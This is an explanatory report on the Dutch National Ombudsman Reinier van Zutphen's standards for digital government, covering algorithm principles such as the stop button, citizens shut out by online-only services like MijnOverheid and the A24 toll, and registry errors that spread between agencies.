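# Reinier van Zutphen on digital government, data sharing and citizens' rights

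## The National Ombudsman and his standards for digital government

The National Ombudsman of the Netherlands independently judges whether public bodies treat citizens properly. The office dates from 1982 and is a High Council of State, an institution separate from the cabinet, like the Court of Audit and the Council of State. The House of Representatives, the lower chamber of parliament, appoints the Ombudsman for six years and may reappoint him.

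Reinier van Zutphen has been National Ombudsman since 1 April 2015. He earlier headed the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, an administrative court, and the Dutch association for the judiciary, according to Dagelijkse Standaard's *Van Zutphen stopt als Nationale ombudsman* (2026). In June 2026 Van Zutphen (2026) wrote to the House that he would like to stay on. But the House began looking for a successor, and his second term ends on 1 April 2027, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Reinier van Zutphen to step down after second term as National Ombudsman* (2026).

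Van Zutphen's work on digital government deals with people who cannot use online-only services, incorrect data that spreads between agencies, and data that could help people but goes unused. Some Dutch terms recur throughout. DigiD is the personal login people use to identify themselves to public bodies online. MijnOverheid ("MyGovernment") is the government's personal web portal, and its Message Box receives official post digitally. A base registry is an official register whose data other public bodies reuse, such as the population register (BRP), which records who someone is and where they live. Under the rule "collect once, use many times", an agency that needs a fact the government already holds takes it from the registry instead of asking the citizen again. This saves many forms, but it also means that one mistake in a registry can reach every agency that uses it.

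### Complaints, interventions and investigations

Under article 9:18 of the General Administrative Law Act, anyone may complain to the Ombudsman about the conduct of an administrative body, as the House's vacancy notice for the post explains (Binnenlands Bestuur's *Nationale Ombudsman*). Under article 9:27, the Ombudsman assesses whether the body behaved properly. Proper conduct (*behoorlijkheid*) differs from lawfulness, since an agency can apply the law correctly and still leave someone without an explanation or send them round five departments. The Ombudsman gives a judgement and makes recommendations, but he cannot annul a decision or order an agency to pay.

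In one case, Waternet, which collects taxes for the water board Amstel, Gooi en Vecht, sent out no assessments for years because of trouble with a new IT system. Once it had repaired the system, residents got several assessments at once, and many ran into money problems. They turned to the Ombudsman mainly because they felt nobody was listening to them, according to his annual report for 2025 (Nationale ombudsman, 2026). He recommended that the water board apologise, talk to residents, inform them clearly and look for a solution with them. Residents have since told his office that they get better help.

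Before taking up a complaint, the office gives the agency a chance to solve the problem itself. Its lightest tool after that is an intervention, in which it asks the agency whether a solution is possible. If a case needs a judgement, Van Zutphen gives it in a letter after a limited investigation or in a report after an extensive one. He can also investigate the structural causes of a problem on his own initiative. He writes letters of concern (*signaalbrieven*), usually to a minister or state secretary, when current events suggest that citizens are about to get into difficulty.

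In 2025 the office received 23,001 requests, of which 16,896 were complaints and signals and the rest questions and other contacts. It dealt with 22,780 requests in the same year:

| How the office dealt with the request | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Listening, information or referral | 19,726 |
| Closed before an investigation began | 1,361 |
| Intervention | 1,063 |
| Judgement by letter | 483 |
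| Closed during an investigation | 98 |
| Judgement in a report | 41 |
| Mediation | 8 |

Only about 2 per cent of requests ended in a formal judgement. Most of the work is helping people find the right office. That year Van Zutphen also sent seventeen letters of concern, up from three in 2024, and started seven own-initiative investigations but completed none.

On 4 June 2026, two weeks after presenting the annual report, van Zutphen (2026) told the House in *Brief van de Nationale ombudsman* that human error had led to double counting in the report's figures. Requests about the tax authority had fallen from 1,099 in 2024 to 868, where the report had shown a rise. There were 208 requests about the benefits office, not 113. The letter gives no new overall total, so it is best to treat the reported total of 23,001 as approximate.

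### The proper-conduct guide

Article 9:27 does not define proper conduct. Successive ombudsmen have done so case by case, and the office publishes the resulting requirements in its proper-conduct guide (*Behoorlijkheidswijzer*). The earlier edition grouped 22 requirements under four core values: open and clear, respectful, involved and solution-oriented, and fair and reliable. The first requirement, transparency, means that citizens must be able to see the procedures that lead to a decision, and the how and why of them, and that government must make sure others can check what it does. The requirement does not mention software, but an agency that cannot explain the output of its own software falls short of it.

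Van Zutphen launched a revised guide in January 2026, after several years of discussion with academics, complaint handlers, other ombudsmen and officials. The National Ombudsman's *Do what is necessary* sets out the new core values in English. They require an agency to keep in good contact with people, "do what is necessary", "work for all citizens" and act fairly. The office added an online checklist that lets complaint handlers pick out the requirements relevant to a case, and the office can now add examples as practice changes.

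The change in wording shifts the focus from officials' manner to results. An official can be "respectful" and "open and clear" without solving anything, whereas "do what is necessary" and "work for all citizens" concern the outcome. Under the aim to "work for all citizens", a digital service that runs flawlessly for nine users in ten still has a problem. The office also wants agencies to use the guide when they design a service, before anyone has complained.

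### Why Van Zutphen wanted more than legal and ethical rules

A vision paper (*Ombudsvisie*) sets out what citizens may expect from government on a whole subject. Van Zutphen published his paper on data and algorithms, whose title means "a citizen is not a data set", on 2 March 2021. It appeared in the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

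The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, set conditions for processing personal data. The Court of Audit published points of attention for government algorithms in January 2021, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights followed in February with guidance on automated decisions. *Een burger is geen dataset* (Govers, Hanse and colleagues, 2021), which investigators wrote for Van Zutphen, accepts these existing frameworks and says that government must comply with them. It objects that such frameworks do not always spell out the citizen's perspective.

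The argument starts from trust, which they see as a foundation of the rule of law and as dependent on a balanced relationship between citizen and government. In their view, data and algorithms upset that balance. Government gathers, shares and stores more and more data about each citizen. This makes citizens more transparent to government, while the technology makes government's actions harder for them to follow. Agencies also used to assess people mainly on their own data, but now they compare people with one another, and those who deviate from the rest attract attention. Such a person may have done nothing wrong and has no obvious way to find out why an official is asking questions.

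An agency could satisfy a lawyer and an ethics board and still leave that person stuck, and the paper tries to address this problem. The need for an extra standard varies by case. SyRI, a government system for flagging possible fraud, proved to focus on poor neighbourhoods, and Govers and colleagues cite it as an example of how such techniques can cause or sustain discrimination. But existing law was enough to deal with SyRI, because a court ruled in February 2020 that it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. An extra standard is needed more where no rule forbids a system and the problem is how an agency responds when the system makes a mistake about someone.

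### Be clear, be accessible, be solution-oriented

Van Zutphen's standard consists of three principles with four duties each. They apply to every stage of an algorithm, from development through use to results. He uses them to assess government conduct and to advise on it.

| Principle | Duty | What an agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Be clear | Map the use of data and algorithms and its purpose | Know which data go into a model, which work process uses the outcome and how it affects citizens; keep control even if a private company supplies the data or algorithm |
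| | Decide in advance who takes part, when and how | Work out which data in the model to discuss with citizens, officials and outside experts, and let them keep asking questions during development |
| | Inform people actively and understandably | Tell citizens and officials when it uses algorithms, even if this does not affect them directly; answer questions; keep the information current |
| | Apply legal and ethical frameworks and record responsibilities | Use inclusive and "clean" data; make sure every layer of the organisation knows who answers for what |
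| Be accessible | Know the citizen behind the data and be reachable | Ask different groups what they need, allow for their limitations and leave nobody behind |
| | Involve citizens as much as possible | Invite them to think about the direct and indirect effects of an algorithm, and go on doing so once it is in use |
| | Be open to questions and complaints | Recognise a complaint about data or algorithms as such; offer channels that suit different people |
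| | Act as one government | Solve the problem for the citizen and arrange corrections with partner organisations behind the scenes |
| Be solution-oriented | Decide in advance what algorithms are and are not for | Settle with citizens and officials what people who do not fit the system need |
| | Build in a stop button | Make it possible to step in and handle a case outside the system |
| | Always offer tailored treatment and personal contact | Tell citizens how to get it; give officials room to depart from the system |
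| | Keep talking and learn from mistakes | Monitor effects, maintain algorithms and data, and regularly ask citizens and front-line staff about their experience |

Much of this is what any decent organisation would say about itself, and phrases such as "as much as possible" make the standards hard to breach. Other parts are more demanding. A citizen must be able to see and understand how a decision was made, which data it used and who can correct an error, and the official on the phone must be able to explain it too. An agency fails that test if it buys a model whose workings its own staff do not understand.

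The duty to inform also extends beyond individual decisions, because people should be able to find out where government uses algorithms even when their own case is not at stake. Govers and colleagues cite Amsterdam, which already listed its algorithms in a public register. The national government opened a register for all public bodies in December 2022, though no law then required them to list their algorithms. The paper makes an exception for the police and the intelligence services, where weighty interests may rule out involving citizens, but the service must still consider the effect on them.

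### The stop button and the official's judgement

The paper's best-known idea is the stop button, which lets a citizen or an official halt an automated process and have the case judged outside it. To show why one is needed, Govers and colleagues describe a woman who kept receiving fines for cars that were not hers, even after she had reported the mistake.

The button requires that both citizens and officials can step in when the system gives wrong results. The system should also flag undesirable deviations as early as possible. There must always be a solution for the person affected, and it must be clear who is responsible for providing it. This last requirement probably matters most in practice, since an official who can pause a process but has no authority to repair the outcome leaves the citizen still waiting for a solution.

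The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions. The stop button also covers any other automated work process built on data and algorithms, including one in which an official signs off at the end. But Govers and colleagues describe it only as a principle. They do not say whether a fine or debt is suspended while someone reviews the case, how quickly an agency has to respond, or what happens when the official thinks the system was right. An agency could therefore install a button that satisfies the text but does little for the person who presses it. It is also not entirely clear how much the button stops. Mostly they mean one person's case, but in discussing the fines they also raise the possibility of stopping the system itself because of its results.

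A related rule is that data and algorithms should support officials rather than replace them. Staff need the professional freedom to depart from an outcome when the situation calls for it, and an organisational culture in which they dare to do so. Human involvement matters more as the effect on the citizen grows.

A strict reading of the rule would forbid many practices that work well. For example, the paper describes a check on whether someone meets the conditions for deferring a payment. If they do, the agency grants the deferral at once; if not, an official handles the application by hand. No official adds anything to the automatic approvals, and few people would want one to. In his 2026 paper on proactive government, Van Zutphen himself wants agencies to award benefits automatically where they can. The rule makes most sense as a protection against unfavourable outcomes, with automatic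 approvals allowed but a person responsible for any refusal.

### Thirty citizens and four agencies

For the vision paper, the investigators read existing research and guidelines and spoke with ministries, the association of municipalities and academics. They also commissioned the research bureau TrueTalk to interview thirty citizens in depth, by telephone or online, about what mattered to them in the government's use of data and algorithms.

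The answers were less hostile than one might expect. One person gave the government a 7 out of 10 and wanted more explanation of the purpose before raising it to an 8. Another had disliked the tax authority filling in the return in advance but had got used to it. Several wanted to be able to reach a human being. One said that against a machine you feel that it is all over, while with a person you can still object. Thirty interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they do show that people without technical training have sensible things to say about purpose, explanation and appeal, which is relevant to what the agencies told the investigators.

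Those agencies were UWV, which pays employee benefits such as unemployment benefit; the social insurance bank SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit; the police; and the tax authority. All four had a framework of norms for their use of data, and all said they weighed or checked the results of an analysis before using them. They treated variables such as ethnicity, nationality and postcode with great caution, and some had stopped using them. One agency would not estimate a risk without a minimum amount of data. Some also saw a chance to find people who were missing out on help, but said the law did not yet allow the data sharing needed.

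None of the four involved citizens directly in developing or using algorithms. They relied on citizen panels, satisfaction surveys and the experience of front-line staff, although most were open to involving people more directly. Some thought that citizens would need specific technical knowledge to contribute. Others reasoned that the algorithms only supported their services and so did not really affect citizens. Neither reason is convincing. The TrueTalk interviews are evidence against the first. The second is weak because an algorithm that selects whose file an official examines affects that person, even if the official takes the final decision.

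The conversations also produced no example of an algorithm directly harming a citizen, which the agencies attributed to officials assessing such cases by hand. This deserves some scepticism, because Govers and colleagues collected the agencies' own account of their practice and did not inspect the models. The tax authority was one of the four agencies, and the researchers themselves cite the childcare benefits scandal as proof of how terribly things can go wrong.

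### What a recommendation can achieve

Van Zutphen cannot compel public bodies to follow his standards, and their record is mixed. Until recently, municipalities had to turn away young people who applied for social assistance until they had spent four weeks looking for work or a course. In 2025, partly at the Ombudsman's urging, the Senate approved a change in the law that lets municipalities drop this waiting period. Injured veterans have fared worse. Van Zutphen, who is also Ombudsman for Veterans, made recommendations to the Ministry of Defence about their compensation in 2021 and again in 2025, but the annual report by the Nationale ombudsman still describes people stuck for years in an opaque procedure. In the House, members tabled four motions that cited him in 2025, and two passed.

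His mandate is also limited to administrative bodies, which increasingly contract work out to private companies. The 2021 principles hold an agency responsible for algorithms and data that it gets from others, but if a citizen has a dispute with the contractor, the Ombudsman may have no power over that company. The *Venice Principles*, which a Council of Europe commission drew up in 2019, recommend that an ombudsman's powers cover public services whoever delivers them. The minister of the interior promised in October 2022 to look into the matter, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Verzendversie Kamerbrief verkenning Nationale ombudsman* (2025). In June 2025 the minister told the House that there seemed to be grounds for wider powers in areas such as income security, law enforcement and care, and planned to publish the full review in 2026.

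One can also ask whether an ombudsman should go as far as Van Zutphen does. His office develops the requirements of proper conduct, he judges agencies by them, and he then presses ministers and parliament to change the law. A court that did all this would be overstepping its role. Such roles are usually kept separate as a safeguard, but here the safeguard is that his judgements are not binding. Wider powers over private contractors would not change this, but making his judgements binding would remove the safeguard and make it much harder to justify letting him write the standards himself.

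## People shut out by online-only public services

Since the start of 2016, Van Zutphen has demanded that public bodies moving their services online always offer another way to use them. He first made this demand about letters from the tax authority and repeated it in 2026 about a toll road.

### The end of the blue envelope

A law that took effect on 1 November 2015 let the Dutch tax authority replace its well-known blue envelopes with digital post to the Message Box of MijnOverheid, and obliged people to accept this. The authority announced that it would send provisional decisions on benefits, which go to five or six million people, only digitally. People could phone a helpdesk to keep receiving paper, but the authority did not publicise this until later. Between November 2015 and March 2016 the number of activated MijnOverheid accounts rose from 2.3 to 4.8 million.

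In January 2016 Van Zutphen responded on the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that digital communication was fine, but some people needed to reach the government in another way, such as by ordinary post. He said older people in particular felt under pressure, and some had told him that a paper letter really mattered to them, the IT news site Computable reported. He published a report on the blue envelope that April.

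A University of Twente study of the change, carried out for the tax authority, found that people were significantly more likely to open a message at once and act on it when it came as a paper letter than when they received an e-mail notification. A letter can lie on the kitchen table until someone deals with it, while newer messages push an e-mail down the inbox.

### A missed vehicle inspection

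Van Zutphen had the Message Box investigated after continued complaints about digital post. *Hoezo MIJNoverheid?* (Verhoef, Hanse and Wesseldijk, 2017) takes its title from a complainant who asked in what sense this was "MY government", since they could do nothing with it. It draws on complaints to the Ombudsman and to Meldpunt Max, a complaints line run by the broadcaster Omroep MAX, and on figures from Logius, the government agency that runs MijnOverheid and DigiD.

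One of their examples, based on such complaints, is Koen, a 35-year-old sales representative. He activated his account years ago, but his post kept arriving on paper, so he stopped checking the Message Box. Then the vehicle authority RDW demanded that he pay a fine for not having his car inspected on time. RDW had always sent him a reminder by post, but this time it had sent the reminder to his Message Box. There he found to his surprise that his settings allowed RDW to write to him digitally.

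This could happen because of the default settings. Until November 2015, anyone who activated an account agreed to digital post from every connected agency they did not untick. When a new agency joined, the system ticked that one too, and if the user did not object within six weeks, the agency could stop sending paper. At least a quarter of users did not visit their account within six weeks of a new message, so they could lose their paper post from an agency without knowing it. Since November 2015 users have had to tick each agency themselves, except the tax authority.

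E-mail notifications help only some people. About 17 per cent of activated accounts had no e-mail address, so their owners got no notification. Lisa, another of the report's examples, is a 24-year-old graduate who activated her account to keep an eye on her affairs during six months abroad. She got a notification about her waste levy, but overlooked it among her other e-mails and came home to a hefty fine. Corry, who is 70, only wanted to see what the Message Box was like. She decided against it and closed the site, but logging in had already activated her account.

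It is hard to tell how many people were harmed. According to Logius, about one in five users who got a new message had not visited their account a year later, though some will have received the same message on paper or on the agency's own website. Of the 496 people who contacted Meldpunt Max about MijnOverheid, 140 had missed a message and 58 had received a fine or a payment demand as a result. Those people chose to complain, so these figures do not show how common such problems are among all users.

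RDW recognised the problem itself. It began sending a paper letter to owners who had not had their car inspected, the day after the inspection expired, so that they could still avoid the fine. This is probably the most useful detail in the investigation, because it shows that an agency can add a second channel by writing only to people who have not responded, without sending everything twice.

### Eleven recommendations, six years later

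The Ministry of the Interior, which is responsible for MijnOverheid, at first told the investigators that the portal only passed on messages. It said that the agencies sending them should deal with any problems and that citizens were responsible for checking their inbox. Van Zutphen objected that only Logius could see who never logged in or whose notifications bounced. After reading a draft of his criticism, the ministry accepted that it had to do more.

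In 2023 he had his investigators check what had come of this. Verhoef, Wilke and Wesseldijk (2023), in *DigiD helpt niet mee* ("DigiD doesn't help"), went through recent complaints, parliamentary papers and reports by the Court of Audit, spoke with interest groups and experts, and put written questions to the ministry and Logius. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered for both. Her signed letter arrived too late for the investigators to use, so they relied on a draft from September 2023. It went through the 2017 recommendations one by one:

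| Recommendation in 2017 | Van Huffelen's draft answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not press people to activate an account | A new law stops agencies from making digital contact compulsory |
| Let people activate an account only with the activation button | New users must complete the whole process and choose which agencies may write to them digitally |
| Find out how well people can use the account | Logius polls users regularly and has also studied people with low literacy |
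| Help people who want paper post again | The helpdesk guides them, and they can ask in writing to deactivate the account |
| Ask citizens how they want to communicate with government | Users help to design and test new versions |
| Write to everyone who has not linked an e-mail address | A letter to about 800,000 people should go out in early 2024 |
| Contact people who leave new messages unread for a long time | Not possible until Logius has rebuilt the Message Box, in 2026 at the earliest |
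| Find out whether the law lets senders know that a message is unread | It does not, except for certain summonses from the Public Prosecution Service |
| Contact people by another route if notifications do not arrive | Logius should start sending them a letter or card in the second quarter of 2024 |
| Let professionals act digitally for their clients | The system is nearly ready, but agencies still have to connect to it |
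| Give non-Dutch people abroad digital access | Citizens of the European Economic Area can get a DigiD since 2020, and all nationalities from 2024 |

Much had improved. People abroad could activate a DigiD by video call instead of travelling to a counter. The ministry now agreed to let people deactivate an account, which it had called impossible in 2017. Progress was slowest on unread messages, which was Koen's problem. The ministry had at first thought that privacy law did not allow it to write to people at their home address about their account.

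By 2023 more than ten million people had an activated account, and 92 per cent of them had linked an e-mail address. Agencies sent over 80 million messages a year, and roughly three in ten, or more than 20 million, were still unopened after six weeks. Many of these did no damage, partly because the tax authority was still sending its letters on paper as well, eight years after announcing that it would phase out its blue envelopes.

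### Acting for someone else

The investigators then narrowed their work to people who wanted digital access but could not get it. Most of these people were acting for someone else.

A court can appoint an administrator to manage a person's money, a guardian to take over their affairs more fully, or a mentor to make decisions about their care. At the start of 2022, 273,000 people in the Netherlands had an administrator. These representatives had no proper way to log in for the people they represented, and neither did parents of young children. DigiD lets one citizen authorise another, but a person under guardianship has no legal power to authorise anyone. As a result, representatives often had to work on paper.

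Some representatives use the other person's DigiD, which is against the rules. Van Huffelen told the House that, until there was a proper solution, she would not stop court-appointed relatives from doing this for someone with an intellectual disability. But relatives told the Ombudsman they were still afraid that a mistake would make them look like fraudsters.

Voluntary authorisation existed, but few agencies supported it. In 2023 Verhoef and colleagues counted about 600 organisations that accepted it, of the 3,000 that offered DigiD login. About 480 of the 600 were pharmacies. Only 21 of the 342 municipalities took part, and RDW and the water boards did not. The investigators give the invented but typical example of Joke, who wants to handle her elderly father's affairs from the other side of the country. His municipality does not accept authorisations, and if she logs in as him, she needs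 the code sent to his phone.

The investigators had asked Logius whether authorisation was available for every organisation that uses DigiD. The answer in the draft reply is "yes", with a reference to an earlier passage in which Van Huffelen writes that not all organisations have connected. Both statements make sense from the ministry's side, because it had built the facility and any agency could join, but Joke still cannot use it. Van Zutphen criticised this way of thinking and said that the state secretary's responsibility did not end with building a system.

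According to the report, he first raised the problem with Logius in April 2014, but he took office a year later, so the letter must date from his predecessor's time. Logius could not say when the problem would be solved. In 2018 the ministry promised to give representatives access in stages, but in 2020 it gave priority to voluntary authorisation. In late 2022 Van Huffelen promised access for administrators, guardians and parents by the end of 2023, and missed that date too. She said that there had been no central, up-to-date register of administrators and guardians, and that every agency had to adapt its own systems. The difficulty is real, since an administrator may handle someone's money but should not see their medical file, though it explains the delay better than the repeated promises. Van Zutphen asked for a realistic plan within three months, and in June 2024 he told the House that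 the problem was still not solved.

### Why digital skills are not enough

Van Zutphen sees this as a problem for more than the shrinking group of people who never learned to use a computer. In a contribution to a Senate meeting on the digital government bill in June 2020, the Nationale ombudsman (2020) wrote that self-reliant citizens were getting stuck too, and that people with good digital skills sometimes wanted to phone someone because they could not work it out. Lisa's case fits this, because she had done everything the system required except notice one e-mail.

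He developed the argument in the Nationale ombudsman's *Position paper rondetafelgesprek digitale inclusie* (June 2024), written for a discussion in the House. Many schemes are complicated and the online information about them is general, so people cannot be sure what applies to them. They may also be afraid to apply, because the digital process is hard to stop once it starts. Computer lessons do not solve either problem. Van Zutphen wants simpler procedures, a chance to correct errors at every stage, and a person people can reach. He favours automatic awards for people who never apply.

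The government has good reasons for putting digital services first. Verhoef and colleagues found in 2017 that saving money was an important motive for MijnOverheid. Digital contact can also be quicker for both sides, and many people like it. Users give MijnOverheid an average of 7.5 to 8 out of 10 in Logius's polls, and they logged in more than 73 million times in 2022. The polls leave out people who do not use the portal, but ten million people do use it. MijnOverheid also no longer accepts a password alone, and requires the DigiD app or a code by text message. This makes logging in harder for some people, but it protects their data better.

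Van Zutphen accepts most of this but objects to compulsion. In 2017 he complained that guardians and administrators had too little digital access, and argued that a right to paper must not become a duty to keep using it. He cited to the Senate a survey of 1,500 people in which half expected the government to communicate only digitally in future, yet a majority still highly valued physical offices.

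The main weakness in Van Zutphen's case is that he did not give the cost of a second channel in either of his two statements to parliament. Telephone lines and counters are expensive, and their cost per user rises as fewer people use them. The strongest reply is that a digital-only service also has costs, but they fall on other people, as when an agency saves postage by not mailing a reminder and someone like Koen has to pay a fine.

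### The energy fund and the duty of care

The Temporary Energy Emergency Fund helped households on low incomes with their energy bills. Only people with a DigiD could apply, and the Ombudsman received several complaints about this. On 4 March 2024 Van Zutphen wrote to the minister for poverty policy asking for a way to apply without a DigiD. The requirement was a particular problem for this fund because people who struggle to pay for heating may well be unable to afford a smartphone or an internet connection.

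Since 1 January 2024, article 2:1 of the General Administrative Law Act has required public bodies to give people appropriate support in their contact with government, whether digital or not. Van Huffelen explained in a 2023 draft reply that each body may decide which groups need which kind of support. Support can include a non-digital alternative where necessary.

The duty of care gives people a claim to suitable help, but does not by itself give everyone a right to a paper form or an appointment at a counter. An agency might instead refer people to one of the government's information points in public libraries, where staff help them go online. That is of little use to someone who cannot get a DigiD. The Court of Audit found that in 2022 these information points reached only 1 per cent of the people who needed such help.

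The rest of the same law, which covers electronic dealings with government, goes further. In 2023 the government planned to bring it into force on 1 July 2024. Van Huffelen told the House that under this law agencies could not simply make digital contact compulsory, and that another channel must always be open to people who cannot or do not want to communicate digitally. People would therefore have a right to some non-digital channel, but not to a particular one, so an agency could presumably offer a telephone line instead of a letter. The word "simply" suggests that parliament can still make exceptions by law, as it did for the tax authority in 2015.

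In his 2024 paper, Van Zutphen warned that the duty of care must not be optional in practice. He wanted public bodies to agree on what support citizens may expect, which would also make it easier to tell when a body has failed to provide it.

### The toll on the A24

The Blankenburg link, a stretch of the A24 motorway near Rotterdam, opened in December 2024 without toll booths. Cameras record number plates, and drivers have three days to pay the €1.57 toll online. They can also pay up to a week in advance or arrange automatic payment. Drivers who miss the deadline get a reminder with a €9 fee. If they still do not pay within two weeks, they are fined €35.

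On 23 June 2026 Van Zutphen wrote to the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, about a tunnel with a digital toll. Darroch (2026), in *Ombudsman says digital toll tunnel breaches equality rules*, reports that Van Zutphen called the signs confusing and the €9 fee disproportionate, but criticised the digital system most strongly. He said it broke rules requiring the government to offer a paper alternative. The government had argued that drivers could take another route and accepted the conditions by using the tunnel. Van Zutphen replied that there was no workable other route, especially when other roads were closed. If people cannot use a public service because it is only digital, he wrote, "that is not freedom of choice but exclusion".

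Darroch adds that about a quarter of people in the Netherlands cannot pay online. This looks high compared with the 2.6 million people, about 15 per cent of the population, whom Van Zutphen's office usually counts as lacking digital skills, but the two figures measure slightly different things.

On 2 September, Karremans sent the House a copy of his answer to the National Ombudsman about the A24 toll (Karremans, 2026, *Afschrift van brief aan Nationale ombudsman over tolheffing op de A24/Blankenburgverbinding*). He promised more noticeable signs with a simpler message by early 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Minister* (2026). He refused to lower the reminder fee, which he said covered the cost of sending and handling a reminder, and he ruled out a barrier with a physical payment point.

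In November, Beckerman (2026) asked the minister on behalf of the Socialist Party, in *Het bericht ‘Digitale tolweg A24 blijft zijn tol eisen’*, whether occasional users really received 100,000 reminders and 50,000 fines a month. According to Transport Online's *A24* (2026), the government sent about 900,000 reminders and 188,000 fines in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 100,000 reminders a month, as in Beckerman's question, but only about 21,000 fines. The ratio of about five reminders to every fine suggests that most late payers were willing to pay and had forgotten or misunderstood the toll. The figures do not show how many of them had no way to pay online.

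Karremans's answer about the barrier also misses part of the request, because a paper alternative does not need a toll booth. The government already traces the owner of a Dutch car to send a reminder, so it could send an ordinary bill first. But if handling a reminder really costs €9, sending everyone a free bill would cost nearly six times as much as the toll it collects, and the tunnel already lost €10 million in its first year. It would be cheaper to send free bills only to people who register as unable to pay online. The tax authority has done something similar since it began replacing its blue envelopes with digital post, and by April 2017 it had exempted almost 70,000 people.

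## Wrong data that spreads between agencies and is hard to correct

For years a woman received traffic fines and motor vehicle tax bills for cars she did not own. She contacted the vehicle authority RDW, the fines agency CJIB and the tax authority, which corrected the mistake. Then new fines arrived, and the agencies told her they could only cancel those too. Van Zutphen investigated her complaint in *Verdwaald in een digitaal doolhof* ("Lost in a digital maze"), his report 2017/114.

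The cause came out only when his office sat down with the three agencies:

1. Someone had registered the cars with false personal details.
2. When fines and tax fell due, the agencies could not trace this owner.
3. Each agency went looking for the right person on its own. If the search failed, an algorithm looked for someone else who fitted by name and date of birth.
4. It kept finding the same woman, and the agencies kept writing to her.

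She shared a surname and a fictitious date of birth with the owner, according to ProDemos' *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten*, a summary of the case for teachers. Migrants whose date of birth is unknown are given 1 January or 1 July of their birth year. Many people therefore share those dates, so a match on surname and date of birth is much weaker evidence of identity for them than for others.

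Cancelling a fine did not correct the match. The next time someone committed an offence in one of the cars, the agencies found the same false details, searched again and matched them to the same woman. Staff sometimes checked a case by hand and decided not to fine her, as Govers and colleagues describe, but nobody investigated why her name kept coming up. Each agency looked for an error in its own system, but the systems were working as intended.

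RDW eventually removed the number plates from her name. The cars then had no registered owner and could not legally be on the road, so CJIB arranged for the police to stop them and identify the drivers. RDW also warned a parking office that might still be using its own outdated records, because she could otherwise have kept getting parking fines after RDW corrected the vehicle register. RDW sent her flowers and a gift voucher.

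Van Zutphen upheld her complaint. He found it careless to write to someone on the basis of two matching details, and said the agencies should have given her an easy way to raise the problem with all of them at once. They had a reason to search, since otherwise anyone who gave false details would escape fines and tax, but they should have checked such a weak match before sending a bill. The government says this type of fraud is no longer possible, because since 2014 people have had to give their citizen service number to register a car.

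### Where a stop button would have acted

In 2021 Govers and colleagues used Van Zutphen's three principles to assess the case, and the agencies failed all of them. The agencies were not clear, because at first they could not explain the fines and nobody knew who was responsible. They were not accessible, because they sent the woman from one office to another when they should have arranged the correction among themselves. They were also not solution-oriented, because they had apparently not thought enough about what would happen if someone gave false details.

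The obvious time for the woman or an official to press a stop button was when she first complained. The button would have had to block the link between her and these cars until someone found out who owned them, since halting a single fine would have achieved no more than the cancellations did. It would also have had to work at all three agencies, because a block at CJIB would not have stopped the tax bills.

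### Why correcting one register is not enough

The GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate data about them. An agency that makes a correction must also tell the recipients of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The recipients may already have made decisions based on the old data, which a notification does not undo. Some agencies also keep their own records, as the parking office may have done.

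*Correctiepunt Basisregistraties* (Spanninga, Postma and colleagues, 2017), a study by the consultancy Berenschot for the interior ministry, explains why citizens have to get errors corrected themselves. No agency may take decisions that belong to another, and each has its own correction procedure, so someone who finds an error has to get it and its consequences repaired at every agency separately. Some agencies use registry data even when they doubt it, because they wrongly believe the law requires them to. Registries also record facts under the date on which someone reported or established them, which makes it hard to correct data retroactively.

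*Grip op gegevens* (2019), by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), looked at all ten base registries, which fall under four ministries. It found that people could see almost all the data about themselves, but that every registry handled corrections differently. Backdated corrections were rarely possible. In none of the registries it examined could people see online which agencies had used their data, so someone who got an error corrected would not know which other agencies to tell. The auditors' good examples included a website where anyone can report a mistake on the map of the Netherlands and follow what happens to the report.

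In 2026 Van Zutphen made the repair of errors at every agency a condition for sharing more data.

### A single point for correcting errors

In 2014 the Court of Audit had recommended one central point, with real authority, to help people with errors that cross several registries. Spanninga and colleagues worked out five options and had officials who deal with such errors assess them:

| Option | What it would do | Assessment | Estimated cost and benefit per year |
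|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Leave corrections to the agencies | Feasible, but of little or no use | – |
| Correction officers | Oblige every relevant agency to appoint one | Feasible, but of little or no use | – |
| Coordinating point | Help citizens, analyse errors and mediate between agencies | Useful and feasible | €2–4 million; €4–8 million |
| National correction director | Also inspect agencies' systems and make them cooperate | Useful, only just feasible | €7–14 million; €9–18 million |
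| Central institute | Also give agencies binding instructions | Very useful to citizens, not feasible enough | – |

They recommended the coordinating point, combined with correction officers at the agencies. They roughly estimated that the national director would cost more than three times as much for the same net benefit of €2 to 4 million. They also expected the two heaviest options to be held up by arguments about powers.

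The size of the problem was uncertain. The agencies knew of a few hundred distressing cases a year, while a public survey pointed to about 22,500 cases in which someone needed more than five contacts to correct personal data.

In 2019 the Court of Audit found that the central point still did not exist, and argued that it must be able to force agencies to correct errors, not just coordinate them. The case of the woman with the fines is some evidence that coordination can be enough, since the agencies solved her problem after Van Zutphen brought them together, although he could not force them to. Coordination is likely to achieve less when agencies disagree about the facts, or when the law stops them from correcting an error they all acknowledge.

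### Convictions in the wrong name

Errors of this last kind occur in criminal justice. *Grootschalige naamfouten in strafrechtelijke vonnissen* (El Abassi and Van Bruggen, 2026) discusses final criminal judgments that carry the wrong name. It contains the answers that Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, gave on 16 April 2026 to questions from El Abassi, an MP for the party DENK.

Between 2014 and mid-May 2025, officials found 867 cases in which the name on a judgment differed from the identity they had established. Van Bruggen put the average at about 50 a year, but 867 cases in just over eleven years is about 76 a year. Some of the differences were typing errors or later changes of name. In about 10 per cent of cases, another real person appeared to have been harmed. Two people were detained after identity checks before it turned out that they were not the offenders. El Abassi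 also asked about press reports of some 50,000 wrong links between names and cases. Van Bruggen could not confirm the reports and said they mixed up different things.

Changes in source registers such as the population register can pass automatically into the criminal justice database. Officials have only been able to reverse these changes since early 2026. It was also unclear who had the power to correct an error, but a new framework has largely settled this. Officials may correct the registration in some circumstances, but only a court can change a final judgment.

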